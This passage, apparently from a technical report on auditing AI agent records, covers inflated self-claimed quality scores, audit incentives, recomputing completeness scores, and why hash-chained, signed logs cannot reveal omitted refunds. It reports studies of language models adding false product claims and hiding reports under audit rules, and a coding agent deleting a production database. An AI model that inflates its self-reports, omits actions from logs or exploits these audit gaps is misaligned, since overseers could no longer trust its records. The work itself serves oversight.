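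Prakash's sensitivity test fits this arithmetic. It covered 36 configurations, combining four shares of dishonest delegates (10%, 30%, 50% and 70%), three sizes of inflation and three pool sizes. Self-claimed scores did worse than random in only ten, mostly those where at least 30% of delegates were dishonest and the inflation was medium (0.25 to 0.35) or high (0.40 to 0.50). In the body of the paper, Prakash calls the effect "real but not universal", which is more accurate than the abstract's claim that it "emerges reliably when dishonest delegates are present".

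A small trial with real models weakly supports the same conclusion. The delegates were Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku, and a copy of Haiku told to answer in one or two sentences. Prakash gave the copy the highest claimed score, 0.95. Over ten reasoning tasks, routing by claimed score averaged 8.90 out of 10, while random choice averaged 9.30. Always choosing Sonnet, the best model, also averaged 9.30, so knowing the true ranking didn't help. Sonnet also judged the answers, and ten tasks are too few to conclude much from a gap of 0.4.

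In both experiments, Prakash decided which delegates would inflate their scores and by how much. The results therefore show what inflation can do to a router, but not how often agents inflate their scores on their own.

### Labels for where a quality score came from

As a remedy, Prakash proposes attaching one of four claim types to every quality score:

- `self_claimed`: the delegate reported the score itself, and nobody has checked it.
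- `runtime_observed`: the software that runs the delegates measured the score from recent work.
- `issuer_attested`: a trusted third party verified the score, and the label has to include who that was and how recent the check is.
- `externally_benchmarked`: an outside service tested the delegate on standard tasks.

Each label applies to a single skill, so a delegate could have a benchmarked score for writing code and only a self-reported one for creative writing. A record's completeness score could use the same labels, in which case the refund record's 0.95 would be `self_claimed`. The second type of label needs care, because "runtime" here means something like the harness, which the audited company may run itself.

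An emitter could also write a flattering label. Prakash's paper leaves signatures for such claims to future work, and an earlier experiment, reported in *LDP* (Prakash, 2026), shows why they would matter. One model combined answers from three delegates on fifteen tasks, and another marked the results out of 10. The combined answers averaged 7.85 when the first model saw only the delegates' answers and 7.65 when it also saw accurate information about each delegate's confidence and verification, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.47). When Prakash instead set one delegate's confidence to 0.99 and falsely marked its answer as verified, the average fell to 6.85, and the marks varied much more from task to task.

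Prakash describes this harm as significant but reports no test of it. If we treat the conditions as separate samples of fifteen, the fall from 7.85 to 6.85 is about 1.2 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. So the experiment gives no sign that accurate labels help, and only a hint that false ones do harm. Readers are still likely to trust the word "verified", so a buyer should ask for the verifier's name and contact details.

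### When misreporting pays

An emitter that weighs costs and benefits will inflate a score when

G > p × F

where G is what it gains from the inflated score, p is the chance that somebody detects the inflation, and F is the penalty if they do. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, use a condition of this form to model people who misreport their circumstances to obtain benefits or credit. Suppose the refund company gains 10 by reporting 0.95 instead of the true figure, and the penalty is 200. Inflating breaks even when p = 10/200, or 5%, and pays whenever detection is less likely than that.

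This assumes that the company keeps its gain after being caught. If detection also cancels the gain, as in the model in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026), inflating pays when (1 − p) × G > p × F. The break-even value of p is then 10/210, or about 4.8%.

The chance of detecting an inflated score is the share of records that somebody checks multiplied by the share of inflated scores that a check would reveal. If checks miss some inflated scores, checking 5% of records gives less than a 5% chance of detection.

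| Records checked | Inflated scores a check notices | Chance of detection | Expected penalty | Result of gaining 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | All | 5% | 10 | Breaks even |
| 10% | Half | 5% | 10 | Breaks even |
| 100% | 1 in 25 | 4% | 8 | Inflating pays |

The last row is the main concern for missing entries, because a reviewer who only rereads the emitter's own file can check every record and still notice few omissions. At a detection rate of 1%, the penalty would have to exceed 1,000 to deter a gain of 10.

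The emitter must also believe that the checks will happen. *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* (2026) points out that a regulator who expects honest reports has no reason to pay for checking them. If emitters realise this, the threat of checks won't deter them. Audits therefore need an enforceable commitment, such as a contract that fixes the share of records to be checked. The paper also includes a safety margin, because a regulator may underestimate the gain from inflating. In the refund example, raising detection to 6% makes the expected penalty 12, which still exceeds the gain if it turns out to be 11.

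### How the choice of records to check changes the incentive

Inflation also depends on which records the overseer checks. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models that report how strongly each part of a question influenced their answer. A verifier can test such a report by changing one part and seeing whether the answer changes, but can test only some of the parts. A natural rule is to test the parts that the model calls important. But each test is a rough estimate, and even a truthful model loses a few points on it. Under this rule, a model scores best by calling no part important, because then no parts are tested.

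Giving the model a bonus for each part it reports creates the opposite problem. If the bonus is B and the penalty is the square of the error, a model can gain by claiming any influence below √B for a part that had none. With a bonus of 0.25, any false claim below 0.5 is worthwhile. As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues set aside some checks that don't depend on the report, so that every part has some chance of being tested. When they told five commercial models the payoffs, the models almost always switched between hiding and truthful reporting as the audit rule changed.

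An overseer of agent records would probably check the ones with low completeness scores first. This rewards inflation, because records with higher scores get less scrutiny. The overseer can keep most checks for low scores but should choose the rest at random from all records, including those scored 1.00.

### Whether later checks make self-reports useful

One can still argue that self-reported scores carry information when somebody may check them later, because false claims then become risky. Prakash's simulation offers some support. Nobody in it checked claims or punished false ones, yet routing by self-claimed score was no worse than random in 26 of 36 configurations. It never matched routing by true quality, but it sometimes beat random routing, so the scores have some value.

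The 26 shouldn't be read as a success rate, though, because Prakash chose the configurations, and half of them had either low inflation or only 10% dishonest delegates. The failures were concentrated in the other half, where self-claimed scores did worse than random in up to ten of eighteen configurations. The grid suggests that later checks don't have to eliminate inflation, as long as they keep it small or rare. That seems feasible, since a score 0.40 too high should be easier to catch than one 0.10 too high.

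Whether an AI system responds to the threat of a check is less certain. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four language models write product listings in a simulated market. Telling the models to be honest did little, and under competitive pressure 63% to 80% of the product features they added were false. Letting customer complaints reduce a seller's rating and sales barely changed what the models wrote. They added substantially fewer false features only when the software also followed each fall in the rating with a note asking the seller to reconsider what it had been doing. With that note and a memory of it, the share of false features fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models with the highest shares, and by 17 and 34 points for the others. The models were fairly old, and newer ones may connect the lower rating to their false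 claims without a note.

Bańka and Chudziak report a more encouraging result. In their simulation, a trader played by GPT-4.1 made typed claims about a proposed trade, and a risk manager audited 30% of proposals. Checking one randomly chosen claim per audit kept the share of bad trades among approved ones at 0.6%, about as low as checking all four. They attribute this to deterrence, but their own condition for honest reporting suggests otherwise. In the setting with the most temptation, an undetected lie gained 2 and a detected lie lost 1, so lying would be unprofitable only if more than two in three lies were detected. Auditing 30% of proposals left lying profitable, yet only 0.4% of approved trades were bad. The model seems to have reported mostly truthfully for some other reason, perhaps its training, so the experiment provides little evidence about how audits would affect an emitter that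 wanted to cheat.

The two studies also differ on how to treat emitters with good records. Bańka and Chudziak suggest that future systems could reduce audits towards zero as an agent builds a reputation for truthful claims. Yang and colleagues assume that buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less, and they raise the penalty to compensate. The second approach is safer for completeness scores. In the refund example, once detection falls below about 5%, inflating the score becomes profitable again unless losing its good reputation would cost the company enough to outweigh the gain.

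For now, it makes more sense to penalize the company than the model, because the model that wrote the refund record's 0.90 may never learn that anyone checked it. A company can read a contract, work out that a gain of 10 isn't worth a 5% risk of losing 200, and change the harness or the list of steps.

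## Recomputing the score and testing the confidence

The refund record contains two numbers that need different tests. The completeness score of 0.95 came from a count, so an auditor with the entries and the counting rule can recompute it. The reconstruction confidence of 0.90 is a prediction, so testing it means trying to rebuild some runs from their records.

### Deriving the score again

Recomputation means deriving a score from the underlying entries by a fixed public rule, so that anyone who does it gets the same result. For the refund record it takes four steps:

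1. Fix the rule and its version, here the twenty steps on refund list version 4, before opening the file.
2. Put the entries into one canonical form, so that two people with the same file count the same things.
3. Derive the score from those entries without reading the emitter's value.
4. Report the emitter's score, the recomputed score and the gap between them.

The version matters because rules change while old scores stay in the files. *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark in which language models fix real software problems and prove their fixes correct, handles this well. Its builders recorded 48,227 check results over five weeks, while the checking code went through hundreds of versions, and 39,786 of the results are labeled with the version that produced them. When the builders tightened a check, they could find the results that the old definition had produced, and they derived 102 again.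 Software computes the final verdict on an item from thirteen check results each time someone asks for it, and the builders never store the verdict. A harness could likewise store the entries and the list version and let the reader's software compute the completeness score.

Converting the entries to canonical form can change the count. One export may write the refund as "120.00" and another as 12,000 cents, or one may use local time and another UTC. If the harness sent a request, got no response and sent it again under the same request number, the file has two lines for one refund. The rule has to state how to treat such cases. Once the entries are in canonical form, the auditor takes a fingerprint of them so that a later reader can confirm that both started from the same input.

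Hiding the emitter's value helps because a human auditor who expects nineteen entries may stop looking for problems after counting nineteen. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) describes a format for hardware benchmarks in which every derived value, such as a median, names its inputs. The audit program recomputes the value from those inputs and compares it with the stored one. The program needs only the archived file, and the rules are simple enough to run without installing extra software.

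Suppose the auditor finds that the entry for one step, `check_policy`, is an empty line. The report could look like this:

```
rule:              refund list version 4; empty entries do not count
emitter_score:     0.95  (19 of 20)
recomputed_score:  0.90  (18 of 20)
gap:               0.05
reason_for_gap:    check_policy has a line but no content
```

A gap like this may have an innocent cause, such as the emitter's own rule counting empty lines, so the reason for the gap matters as much as its size. A gap of zero is also weaker evidence of completeness than it looks, because neither count includes steps that the list omits or events that nobody wrote down.

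A recomputation should also state its own coverage. *Replay Is a Family of Assertions* (2026), which examines whether software can replay stored agent runs, describes a public verifier that reports a pass for 4,919 of the 5,540 runs in a database, or 89%. The other 586 completed runs and 35 incomplete runs are outside the verifier's scope. The same database has 36,251 entries for model requests and 36,227 for responses, and the import software preserves this difference of 24 instead of repairing it. An auditor should want the unrepaired data, because a repaired file can score higher than the records the emitter kept.

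### The Decision Evidence Maturity Model

Counting steps treats every entry alike, although an auditor usually has a specific question, such as who authorised a refund. *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* specifies a method, DEMM for short, that scores how much of a single decision a reader can reconstruct. It begins with eight properties, which its software reduces to seven by merging the identity of whoever acted with the authority they acted under. The software then puts each property into a category:

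- Fully fillable: a reader can recover the value.
- Partially fillable: there is relevant evidence, with a gap that the software describes.
- Structurally unfillable: there is no value to recover, for example because no system kept it.
- Opaque: the property is the model's internal reasoning, which the record cannot expose. DEMM substitutes an "authorisation envelope", meaning the inputs the agent had, the constraints on it and the actions open to it.
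- Conflicting: two sources disagree. The method defines this category, but the software does not yet score it.

The score is an average of seven weights:

completeness = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₇) / 7

Fully fillable and opaque properties have a weight of 1, and unfillable properties have a weight of 0. The weight of a partially fillable property is a confidence between 0 and 1, with a default of 0.5.

Here is how run 8841 might come out, supposing that the full file includes the order details and a snapshot of the agent's permissions.

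| Property | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Full | The harness captured the order the agent read |
| Action boundary and configuration | Full | The file has the snapshot of permissions |
| Output action | Full | The harness captured a request for $120 to the original card |
| Reasoning | Opaque | The file has only the model's stated reason |
| Actor identity and authority | Partial | Staff share one login |
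| State after the action | Partial | Nothing confirms that the bank paid |
| Policy basis | Unfillable | The `check_policy` entry is empty |

With the default weights, the record scores (3 + 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 0) / 7, or 71%. Other defensible choices give very different results.

| Weights | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Partial 0.5, opaque 1 (the default) | 5.0 | 71% |
| Partial 0.95, opaque 1 | 5.9 | 84% |
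| Partial 0.5, opaque 0 | 4.0 | 57% |
| Partial 0, opaque 0 | 3.0 | 43% |

The 84% comes from accepting the emitter's own confidence of 0.95 for the two partial properties. An auditor could recompute that score perfectly and still be relying on the emitter's assessment of itself, because that confidence is an input. Using the same published weight for every emitter is safer. The paper acknowledges that the default of 0.5 isn't calibrated either, but the emitter can't raise it.

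The weight for opaque reasoning is more contentious. The argument for full marks is that nobody can reliably reconstruct a neural network's reasoning afterwards, and that an overseer can still check whether the agent stayed within its authority. This is a reasonable argument for leaving the property out of the average but a poor one for awarding the point, because the weight stays at 1 however incomplete the substituted envelope is. In run 8841, the envelope lacks the refund policy. The paper's reconstructions of three public incidents, including a Replit coding agent's deletion of a production database, have the same problem. Public reports did not include the policy or the tool permissions, so those properties scored zero, yet the reasoning still earned its full point. Each incident scored 57%, and would score 43% without that point.

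The paper also applies the method to 140 invented scenarios, twenty for each figure below. "Cross-stack" runs use tools outside the software that manages the agent, where trace information is easily lost.

| Architecture | Within one stack | Cross-stack |
|---|---|---|
| Several agents working together | 67.5% | 53.6% |
| Single agent with tools | 85.0% | 71.1% |
| Agent with human approval | 94.3% | 79.3% |
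| Conventional rule-based system | 100.0% | Not applicable |

The order is plausible, because human approvals leave evidence of who authorised an action, while delegation between agents makes that harder to trace. But these numbers can't confirm the explanation, because the same author wrote the scenarios and the scoring software, and built the expected weaknesses into the rules. The paper describes the range as "implementation behaviour, not external validation". All 140 scenarios also receive the full point for opaque reasoning. Without it, the range would be 39% to 86% instead of 54% to 100%.

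The average also hides the most serious gap in run 8841, which is that the record doesn't show whether company policy allowed the refund. DEMM's second output handles this better. It rates each property on a five-level scale, from evidence that staff assemble by hand after a challenge to evidence that the organisation monitors continuously, and takes the lowest level among the properties that the questions depend on.

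### How often simple checks overclaim

Many organisations check that a log exists or that a file fits its schema, and conclude that the record is good enough without scoring its properties. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) measures how often such checks produce an overclaim. It uses 64 test cases built from eight kinds of evidence, such as signed delegation tokens and tool-firewall logs. Eight cases are complete, and each of the others is damaged in one of seven ways, for instance by removing the policy or making the recorded identities disagree. Because the generator did the damage, fixed rules can label what each case lacks. A case counts as sufficient only if it has every property the question needs.

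| Check | Cases declared sufficient | Overclaims | Overclaim rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trace exists | 56 | 48 | 75% |
| A file fits its schema | 56 | 48 | 75% |
| A ledger entry exists | 40 | 32 | 50% |
| Four standard kinds of document all exist | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| The format's own validator passes | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| A scorer examines each property | 8 | 0 | 0% |

A check that always answered "sufficient" would have overclaimed on 87.5% of the cases, so the trace check did only slightly better. But these rates depend heavily on the mix of cases. The trace check passed 48 of the 56 insufficient cases, or 86%. If half the cases had been complete and the check had still passed 86% of the insufficient ones, its overclaim rate would have been about 43%.

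In the bottom half of the table, the document checklist and the validators reached exactly the same verdicts as the property scorer, without examining each property. The scorer should add value by locating the gap, but only 56.25% of its 512 judgements about individual properties were right, and only 25% where identities conflicted. It is deliberately conservative and marks evidence as insufficient in unclear cases, so a better scorer might do more. The test may also have been easy for the validators, because every damaged case in this set broke the rules of its format, while a real record can follow those rules and still never mention a policy.

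Like the DEMM scenarios, these cases are synthetic and cannot show how common overclaims are in practice. Solozobov reports perfect agreement between two labelling passes, but both applied the same rules mechanically, so the agreement shows only that the rules are repeatable. The benchmark treats opaque evidence as insufficient, whereas DEMM gives it full marks. An auditor given a score from either needs to ask which convention produced it.

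### Testing reconstruction confidence

DEMM-Bench defines a measure of whether an emitter's confidence values match the labels but reports no value for it. An auditor can run the equivalent test on refund records by attempting reconstructions. The test needs more than one attempt because predictions of 0.90 should fail one time in ten.

The auditor first decides what counts as a correct rebuild. For a refund, somebody might have to establish which order it was for, how much the agent paid, where the money went, who authorised it and what the agent had read beforehand. If any answer is wrong or missing, the rebuild fails. The auditor then draws records at random and gives them to a person who can't see the stated confidence or question the company's staff.

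Checking the answers requires a source outside the record. The payment processor's ledger can confirm the amount and the destination, but it can't show what the agent had read. To check that, the auditor can stage a run by planting an order, watching the agent handle it and taking notes. Somebody else later tries to rebuild the run from the harness's file, and the auditor compares the result with the notes. Staged runs may be tidier than live ones, so the test should include both.

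Running the agent again is not a substitute. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (Ozturk and Aydiner, 2026) cites an experiment in which a model received the same prompt 1,000 times, at the setting meant to remove randomness, and produced 80 different outputs. If the agent pays the same refund on a rerun, it may have taken different steps to get there, and if it refuses, that doesn't prove the record wrong.

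The auditor should also fix the sample size and the marking rule in advance, because awkward cases are easy to discard afterwards. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) do this for claims about AI research agents in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*. They fix the task, budget, scoring and stopping rules before the run, account for every audit that starts, even if nobody completes it, and have a program recompute the decision from frozen records. For refunds, accounting for every case means counting an unreadable file as a failed rebuild. Ning and colleagues ran and replayed their audits themselves and issued no formal certificates, which would need an independent authority under their protocol.

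Suppose the emitter stated a confidence of 0.95 for each of 100 sampled records, and people could rebuild 70 of them. The Brier score used earlier for quiz answers, the average of (p − y)², works here too, with y set to 1 for a successful rebuild and 0 for a failure. Each success adds (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025, and each failure adds (0.95 − 0)² = 0.9025. The mean is

(70 × 0.0025 + 30 × 0.9025) / 100 = 0.27

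An emitter that had honestly stated 0.70 would have scored

(70 × 0.09 + 30 × 0.49) / 100 = 0.21

Always stating 0.50, which gives no information about the outcome, would have scored 0.25, so the confident emitter did worse than that. This happened because the score squares each error, which penalizes confident failures heavily.

When every record has the same stated confidence p and a share f of rebuilds succeed, the Brier score splits into two parts:

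Brier score = f(1 − f) + (p − f)²

The (p − f)² part is the penalty for stating the wrong rate, here 0.25² or about 0.06. An emitter can remove it by stating 0.70. The f(1 − f) part, here 0.21, remains unless the emitter can tell good records from bad ones and gives them different numbers. Suppose it states 0.95 for 60 records, of which 57 can be rebuilt, and 0.325 for the other 40, of which 13 can. The total is still 70 successes, but the Brier score falls to 0.12. Those numbers would also help an overseer far more, because they identify the 40 records that need attention.

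A small test can refute a high confidence much more easily than it can support one. If the true success rate were 95%, seven or fewer successes in ten attempts would happen only about 1% of the time, so a result of seven out of ten is already strong evidence of overconfidence. Ten successes out of ten prove little. The calculation that Ning and colleagues use for a run of attempts with no hits works here for a run with no failures:

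highest plausible failure rate = 1 − α^(1/n)

where n is the number of attempts and α is the accepted chance of being wrong. With α at 0.05 and ten attempts, the failure rate could still be as high as 26%. It takes 59 successes in a row to bring that limit below 5% and so support a claim of 0.95.

After the test, "70 of 100 sampled records rebuilt" could replace the 0.90 in the refund record, together with the date and the harness version. The result describes records like those in the sample, so a new harness or a new kind of refund needs a new test.

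### Declared and grounded confidence

Ozturk and Aydiner's proposed record format for AI answers keeps an unsupported claim of confidence apart from a calculated one. It has a field for declared confidence and another for grounded confidence, which software calculates from signals about the evidence. The format also stores the gap:

gap = declared confidence − grounded confidence

If a model's declared confidence is 0.90 and the confidence supported by its evidence is 0.60, the gap is 0.30. An overseer could review the records with the largest gaps first. If a value is unavailable, the format requires a null and a reason, and forbids substituting zero or a default. The refund record's confidence would then read "declared 0.90, grounded null, no calculation available", so no gap could be calculated.

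Grounded confidence, unlike the rebuild rate in the previous test, is the output of a formula, which the emitter usually runs. The confidence that the model declares can also still affect the label. Under one set of labelling rules in the specification, an answer with an evidence score of 0.40 and a grounded confidence of 0.40 is "uncertain" if the model declared 0.30, but "probable" if it declared 0.50, provided that its sources are current and don't conflict. A model can thus improve the label by declaring a higher value without adding any evidence, although it can't reach the top label, "stable", this way.

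A test on a live record shows why the null matters. Ozturk and Aydiner's verifiers run six checks, one of which confirms that the stored gap equals the difference between the two confidence values. On the operator's view of a production record, one check passed, three failed and two returned "NOT MEASURED", including the confidence gap check. The signature was valid, but nobody could confirm the gap from that view. The verifiers counted the missing result as neither a pass nor a failure, and they did not accept the record. An auditor's software should do the same, because a program that skips the checks it can't perform will report the best results for the files with the least data.

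### What a matching score confirms

Recomputing a stored value does not test the inputs, even if the two values match perfectly. Nadaf (2026) is unusually open about this limitation in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, which investigates why training a language model on narrow bad advice can make it misbehave more widely. An appendix sorts all 3,829 entries in the study's numerical record by how much checking each has received.

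| Checking received | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nadaf recomputed it from a raw file, and it matched | 213 | 6% |
| The original run logged a recomputation that matched | 767 | 20% |
| Software derived it from raw material, with no comparison on record | 762 | 20% |
| Stored, and never recomputed by anyone | 2,081 | 54% |
| Used in the write-up but absent from the record | 6 | Under 1% |

Nadaf also ran 24 checks on the paper's main results, and all of them matched. We can't assume the 2,081 unchecked entries are as accurate, because authors take the most care over their main results. The labels are still a good idea for agent records. For example, an auditor could see where to start in a refund log that marked each total as "recomputed", "derived" or "never checked".

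Nadaf warns that the counts describe "checking received, not … correctness". If a grader mislabelled a model's answer, the check recomputes the average from the wrong label and still reports a match. Similarly, if a harness logs a $120 refund when the bank paid $210, anyone who adds up the month's refunds from the log will get the emitter's total, which will be $90 too low.

Recomputing can still expose some faults in the inputs. While checking the record, Nadaf found that ten files, totaling 7,000 rows, were byte-for-byte copies of files from another part of the project. Two curves that looked like separate measurements came from one set of model outputs, averaged in two ways. Counting both would have overstated the evidence, just as duplicate entries in a refund log can make it appear to cover more runs than it does.

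Getting the same score on recomputation doesn't show that the scoring rule is sound either. One field in Ozturk and Aydiner's system scores how well evidence supports a claim by how many words the two share. They tested whether this score could separate evidence that contradicts a claim from evidence that doesn't address it. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.008, so it ranked the pairs in the wrong order almost every time. Evidence that contradicts a claim often repeats most of the claim's words. A program can recompute this field exactly and still get the same misleading score.

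### Two programs from one team

An emitter may offer a second program as proof that its score is right. Ozturk and Aydiner's Python and TypeScript verifiers gave identical verdicts on all six checks for each of two synthetic records. This is useful evidence against coding slips, such as a rounding error in one language. But both programs came from the organisation that developed the format, and the researchers call the result agreement, not independent replication.

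Suppose each of two programs has a 10% chance of missing a certain fault. If their errors were unrelated, both would miss it only 1% of the time. If both programmers worked from the same mistaken rule, both programs would miss it 10% of the time, and running the second would add nothing. Programs from one team usually fall somewhere between these cases, and the number of matching results doesn't show where, because shared mistakes also produce matches.

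In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) test agents in software that changes during a task, for instance by moving a clinic appointment after the agent has read its location. After each run, a second program rebuilds the verdict from archived evidence. It agreed with the main evaluator on all 123 runs in the reported results, apart from one calendar condition in the clinic task that it couldn't rebuild. The team states that the second program is "independent" in the sense that its code is separate, though the same people wrote it and it works from the same archive.

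Kadu and colleagues then tested their checks on deliberately corrupted archives. Their system accepted none of the 26 corrupted episodes that its designers had built blind from the rules. It caught 25 of 39 from an external generator, while simple log checks caught only 4. The 123 earlier agreements had not revealed that the system would miss the other 14.

An auditor can use this method for the refund score. Someone outside the company copies a few records, then changes an amount in one, duplicates an entry in another and deletes a required step from a third. The auditor runs the recomputation on all of them without knowing which were altered or how. A program that follows the rule should detect the missing step, because refund list version 4 includes it, but it will not detect the deletion of a second refund that the list gave no reason to expect.

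## Why a valid record can still be missing entries

A company can truthfully report that its log passes every tamper check even if the log is missing a refund. Those checks compare the entries with one another, with a key and sometimes with a fingerprint stored elsewhere. They can detect a changed entry but not an event that was never logged, because there is no entry to compare.

### What a hash chain and a signature prove

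The decision log that Shaw tested uses a typical chaining rule:

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the i-th entry in canonical form, ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end, and SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any data into a fixed-length fingerprint. Each fingerprint hᵢ depends on its own entry and, through hᵢ₋₁, on every earlier entry. The first calculation uses a fixed starting value, h₀.

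Suppose the refund agent's log has four entries. The fingerprints here are invented and shortened.

| Entry | Content | Calculated from | Stored fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read order 8841 | h₀ and entry 1 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Refund $120 | 7c1e and entry 2 | a904 |
| 3 | Read order 8850 | a904 and entry 3 | 3fd2 |
| 4 | Refund $45 | 3fd2 and entry 4 | e85b |

To verify the log, a program repeats the calculations from the first entry and compares each result with the stored fingerprint. If someone changes $120 to $12, the check fails because the result for entry 2 is no longer a904. If someone deletes entry 2, the check fails because the program combines 7c1e with entry 3 and doesn't get 3fd2.

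Suppose a crash destroys entry 4. The program recalculates 7c1e, a904 and 3fd2, finds that all three match and reaches the end of the file. None of those calculations uses entry 4, so the log passes. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes screening software for AI agents that design genomes, states the general rule that "every prefix of a valid chain is itself a valid chain". The verifier in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports whether the chain is valid, how many events it checked and where it found the first mismatch. For the damaged refund log, it would report a valid chain of three events. A reader could tell from this that an entry was missing only if they already knew there should be four.

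A digital signature adds evidence about who wrote the text. The emitter signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Without the private key, an intruder who changes the stored file can recompute the fingerprints but can't sign them. Signatures don't protect against the emitter, which has the key and can sign an altered log. They also don't reveal that the end of a log is missing. If the harness signed each fingerprint as it went along, the three-entry log still ends with a valid signature, the one on 3fd2.

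*Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization* (Bradley B., 2026) points out that a signature made when someone retrieves a record is weaker than one made at the time of the decision. If the company signs its March log in June, when the auditor asks for it, the signature covers only what the log contained in June.

Some formats help reveal when the end of a log is missing. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed logging standard, recommends that each session end with a closing entry that gives the number of entries. A crash would leave the log without that closing entry, which monitoring software should detect. But an emitter can still hide a refund by deleting its entry, then writing and signing a new closing entry with a lower count. According to Shaw, a later revision of the format adds signed completeness statements. These have the same weakness, because a signature confirms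 who made the statement, not whether it is true.

### What an outside checkpoint adds

Suppose that after entry 4 the harness sends the entry count, four, and the last fingerprint, e85b, to a party outside the company. The three-entry log now fails because it is too short. A rewritten four-entry log also fails because its last fingerprint is different.

*The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026), another proposed standard, sets conditions for such an arrangement. The company declares how often it will send checkpoints, so the outside party notices when one doesn't arrive. It also supplies a proof that the log has only grown since the previous checkpoint, and the outside party checks that this previous checkpoint matches the last one it accepted. Without this check, the company could keep two versions of the log, each of which would pass its own checks.

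Mih calls the outside party a witness, but it is not a witness in the sense used so far, because it receives only fingerprints and never sees the agent's actions. Its signature also has a narrow meaning, since under *tlog cosignature*, a specification for signing checkpoints, the signer states only the fingerprint of the largest consistent version of the log it has observed by a given time.

Here is how the two protections would work for the $45 refund in the example.

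| What happens to the refund's entry | Does the chain verify? | Does an outside checkpoint expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone changes the amount and leaves the fingerprints alone | No | Not needed |
| Someone changes the amount and recomputes the chain | Yes | Yes, if the checkpoint covers the entry |
| The entry disappears after a checkpoint covers it | Yes | Yes |
| The entry disappears before a checkpoint covers it | Yes | No |
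| The harness never writes the entry | Yes | No |
| The harness writes it to a second, private log | Yes | No |

More frequent checkpoints reduce the risk in the fourth row. The design in *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) creates a checkpoint at every iteration of the agent's loop, so at most one iteration's entries are unprotected. In the logs that Shaw exported, up to several hundred entries at a time had no checkpoint yet. Mih would forbid a company from presenting such entries as stronger than an ordinary log. But no checkpoint schedule helps with the risks in the last two rows, because the outside party can only protect what the company chooses to put in the log.

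### Two histories with the same log

Zhao proves this weakness formally. The model assumes, in the emitter's favor, that the emitter may leave out an action but never records one it did not take. Other parties, such as the payment processor, keep accurate, independent records that the emitter can't alter. A "world" is one possible history of the period, including its records, that fits these assumptions. The auditor applies a rule that classifies a claim as supported, contradicted or undecided, based on the records the auditor reads. The rule is sound if it never classifies a false claim as supported or a true claim as contradicted.

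Take the claim that every refund the agent paid on Monday had a manager's approval, and suppose the auditor has only the agent's log.

| | What happened | The agent's log | The claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | The agent paid $120 and $45, both approved | $120, $45 | True |
| World 2 | The agent paid $120 and $45, both approved, and $300 that nobody approved | $120, $45 | False |

The auditor reads the same file in both worlds, so the rule must return the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong in World 2, and "contradicted" in World 1. A sound rule must therefore leave the claim undecided. Zhao calls this the same-records lemma.

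The coverage corollary extends the lemma from one pair of worlds to every log of this kind. If a violating action could always have taken place without changing the independent records that the auditor reads, then no sound rule ever supports the claim. In any world where the claim is true, we can add one violating action and have the emitter omit it. The records stay the same but the claim becomes false, so the lemma applies. An auditor who reads only the emitter's records is always in this position.

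It also follows that integrity checks can't show that a record is complete. In World 2, the harness can chain, sign and checkpoint the entries for $120 and $45 exactly as it does in World 1. The $300 refund was never entered, so its omission changes no fingerprint, and all the checks pass in both worlds. The payment processor's ledger lists the $300 refund only in World 2, so an auditor who reads it can tell the two worlds apart.

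Zhao proves a similar result for approvals. If the agent's log is the only evidence that a manager approved the $120 refund, no sound rule can support the claim. The agent is assumed to be honest only about its own actions, so it may still log an approval that nobody gave.

### What the proof assumes

Each of the model's assumptions can fail, and the consequences differ.

| Assumption | What changes if it fails |
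|---|---|
| The emitter can omit an action | Its log could support the claim, because a missing entry would mean that no action took place |
| The emitter never invents an action | Its log still can't support the claim, and a violation that appears only there no longer refutes it |
| Independent records are accurate | A payment missing from the ledger could make a false claim look true, and a wrong entry could refute a true one |
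| The emitter can't alter independent records | They are worth no more than the emitter's own, and the coverage corollary applies again |
| The account holder gave any approval recorded for the account | The approval shows only that somebody used the account |

The first assumption is the one a company can usefully try to make false. If the payment processor accepted refunds only through one gateway, and that gateway could not issue a refund without writing an entry, an unrecorded refund would be impossible. Zhao allows for this, since an independent record of every action is only one way to rule out a hidden violation. But someone outside the company has to confirm that refunds can't reach the processor another way. Otherwise, the auditor is still relying on the emitter's word.

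Assuming that the emitter never invents entries strengthens the result, because allowing invented entries would add more possible worlds and make support no easier. That assumption is not always realistic. A harness can seal an invented entry into a valid chain, and duplicates can also arise by accident. Shaw read the code of the system in the experiment and concluded that if the database saved a decision but lost the connection before confirming it, a retry could record the same call twice. This did not happen in the tests, but an auditor who saw such a pair might think the agent had paid twice.

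Soundness is also a strict standard, because it forbids error in every possible world. Auditors of company accounts, by contrast, accept some risk of error, and Zhao leaves sampling and materiality aside. A reader may reasonably judge World 2 unlikely, but the log fits both worlds equally well, so the evidence for that judgement has to come from elsewhere, such as tests of the harness or the company's past conduct.

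### Why one exception is enough

Refuting the claim is much easier. Suppose the processor's ledger shows a $300 refund from an account that only the agent uses, and the managers' approval system, run by another party, has no approval for it. If the approval system's record is complete for the period in which somebody could have approved the refund, these records are enough to show that the claim is false, no matter how many other refunds are missing from the agent's log.

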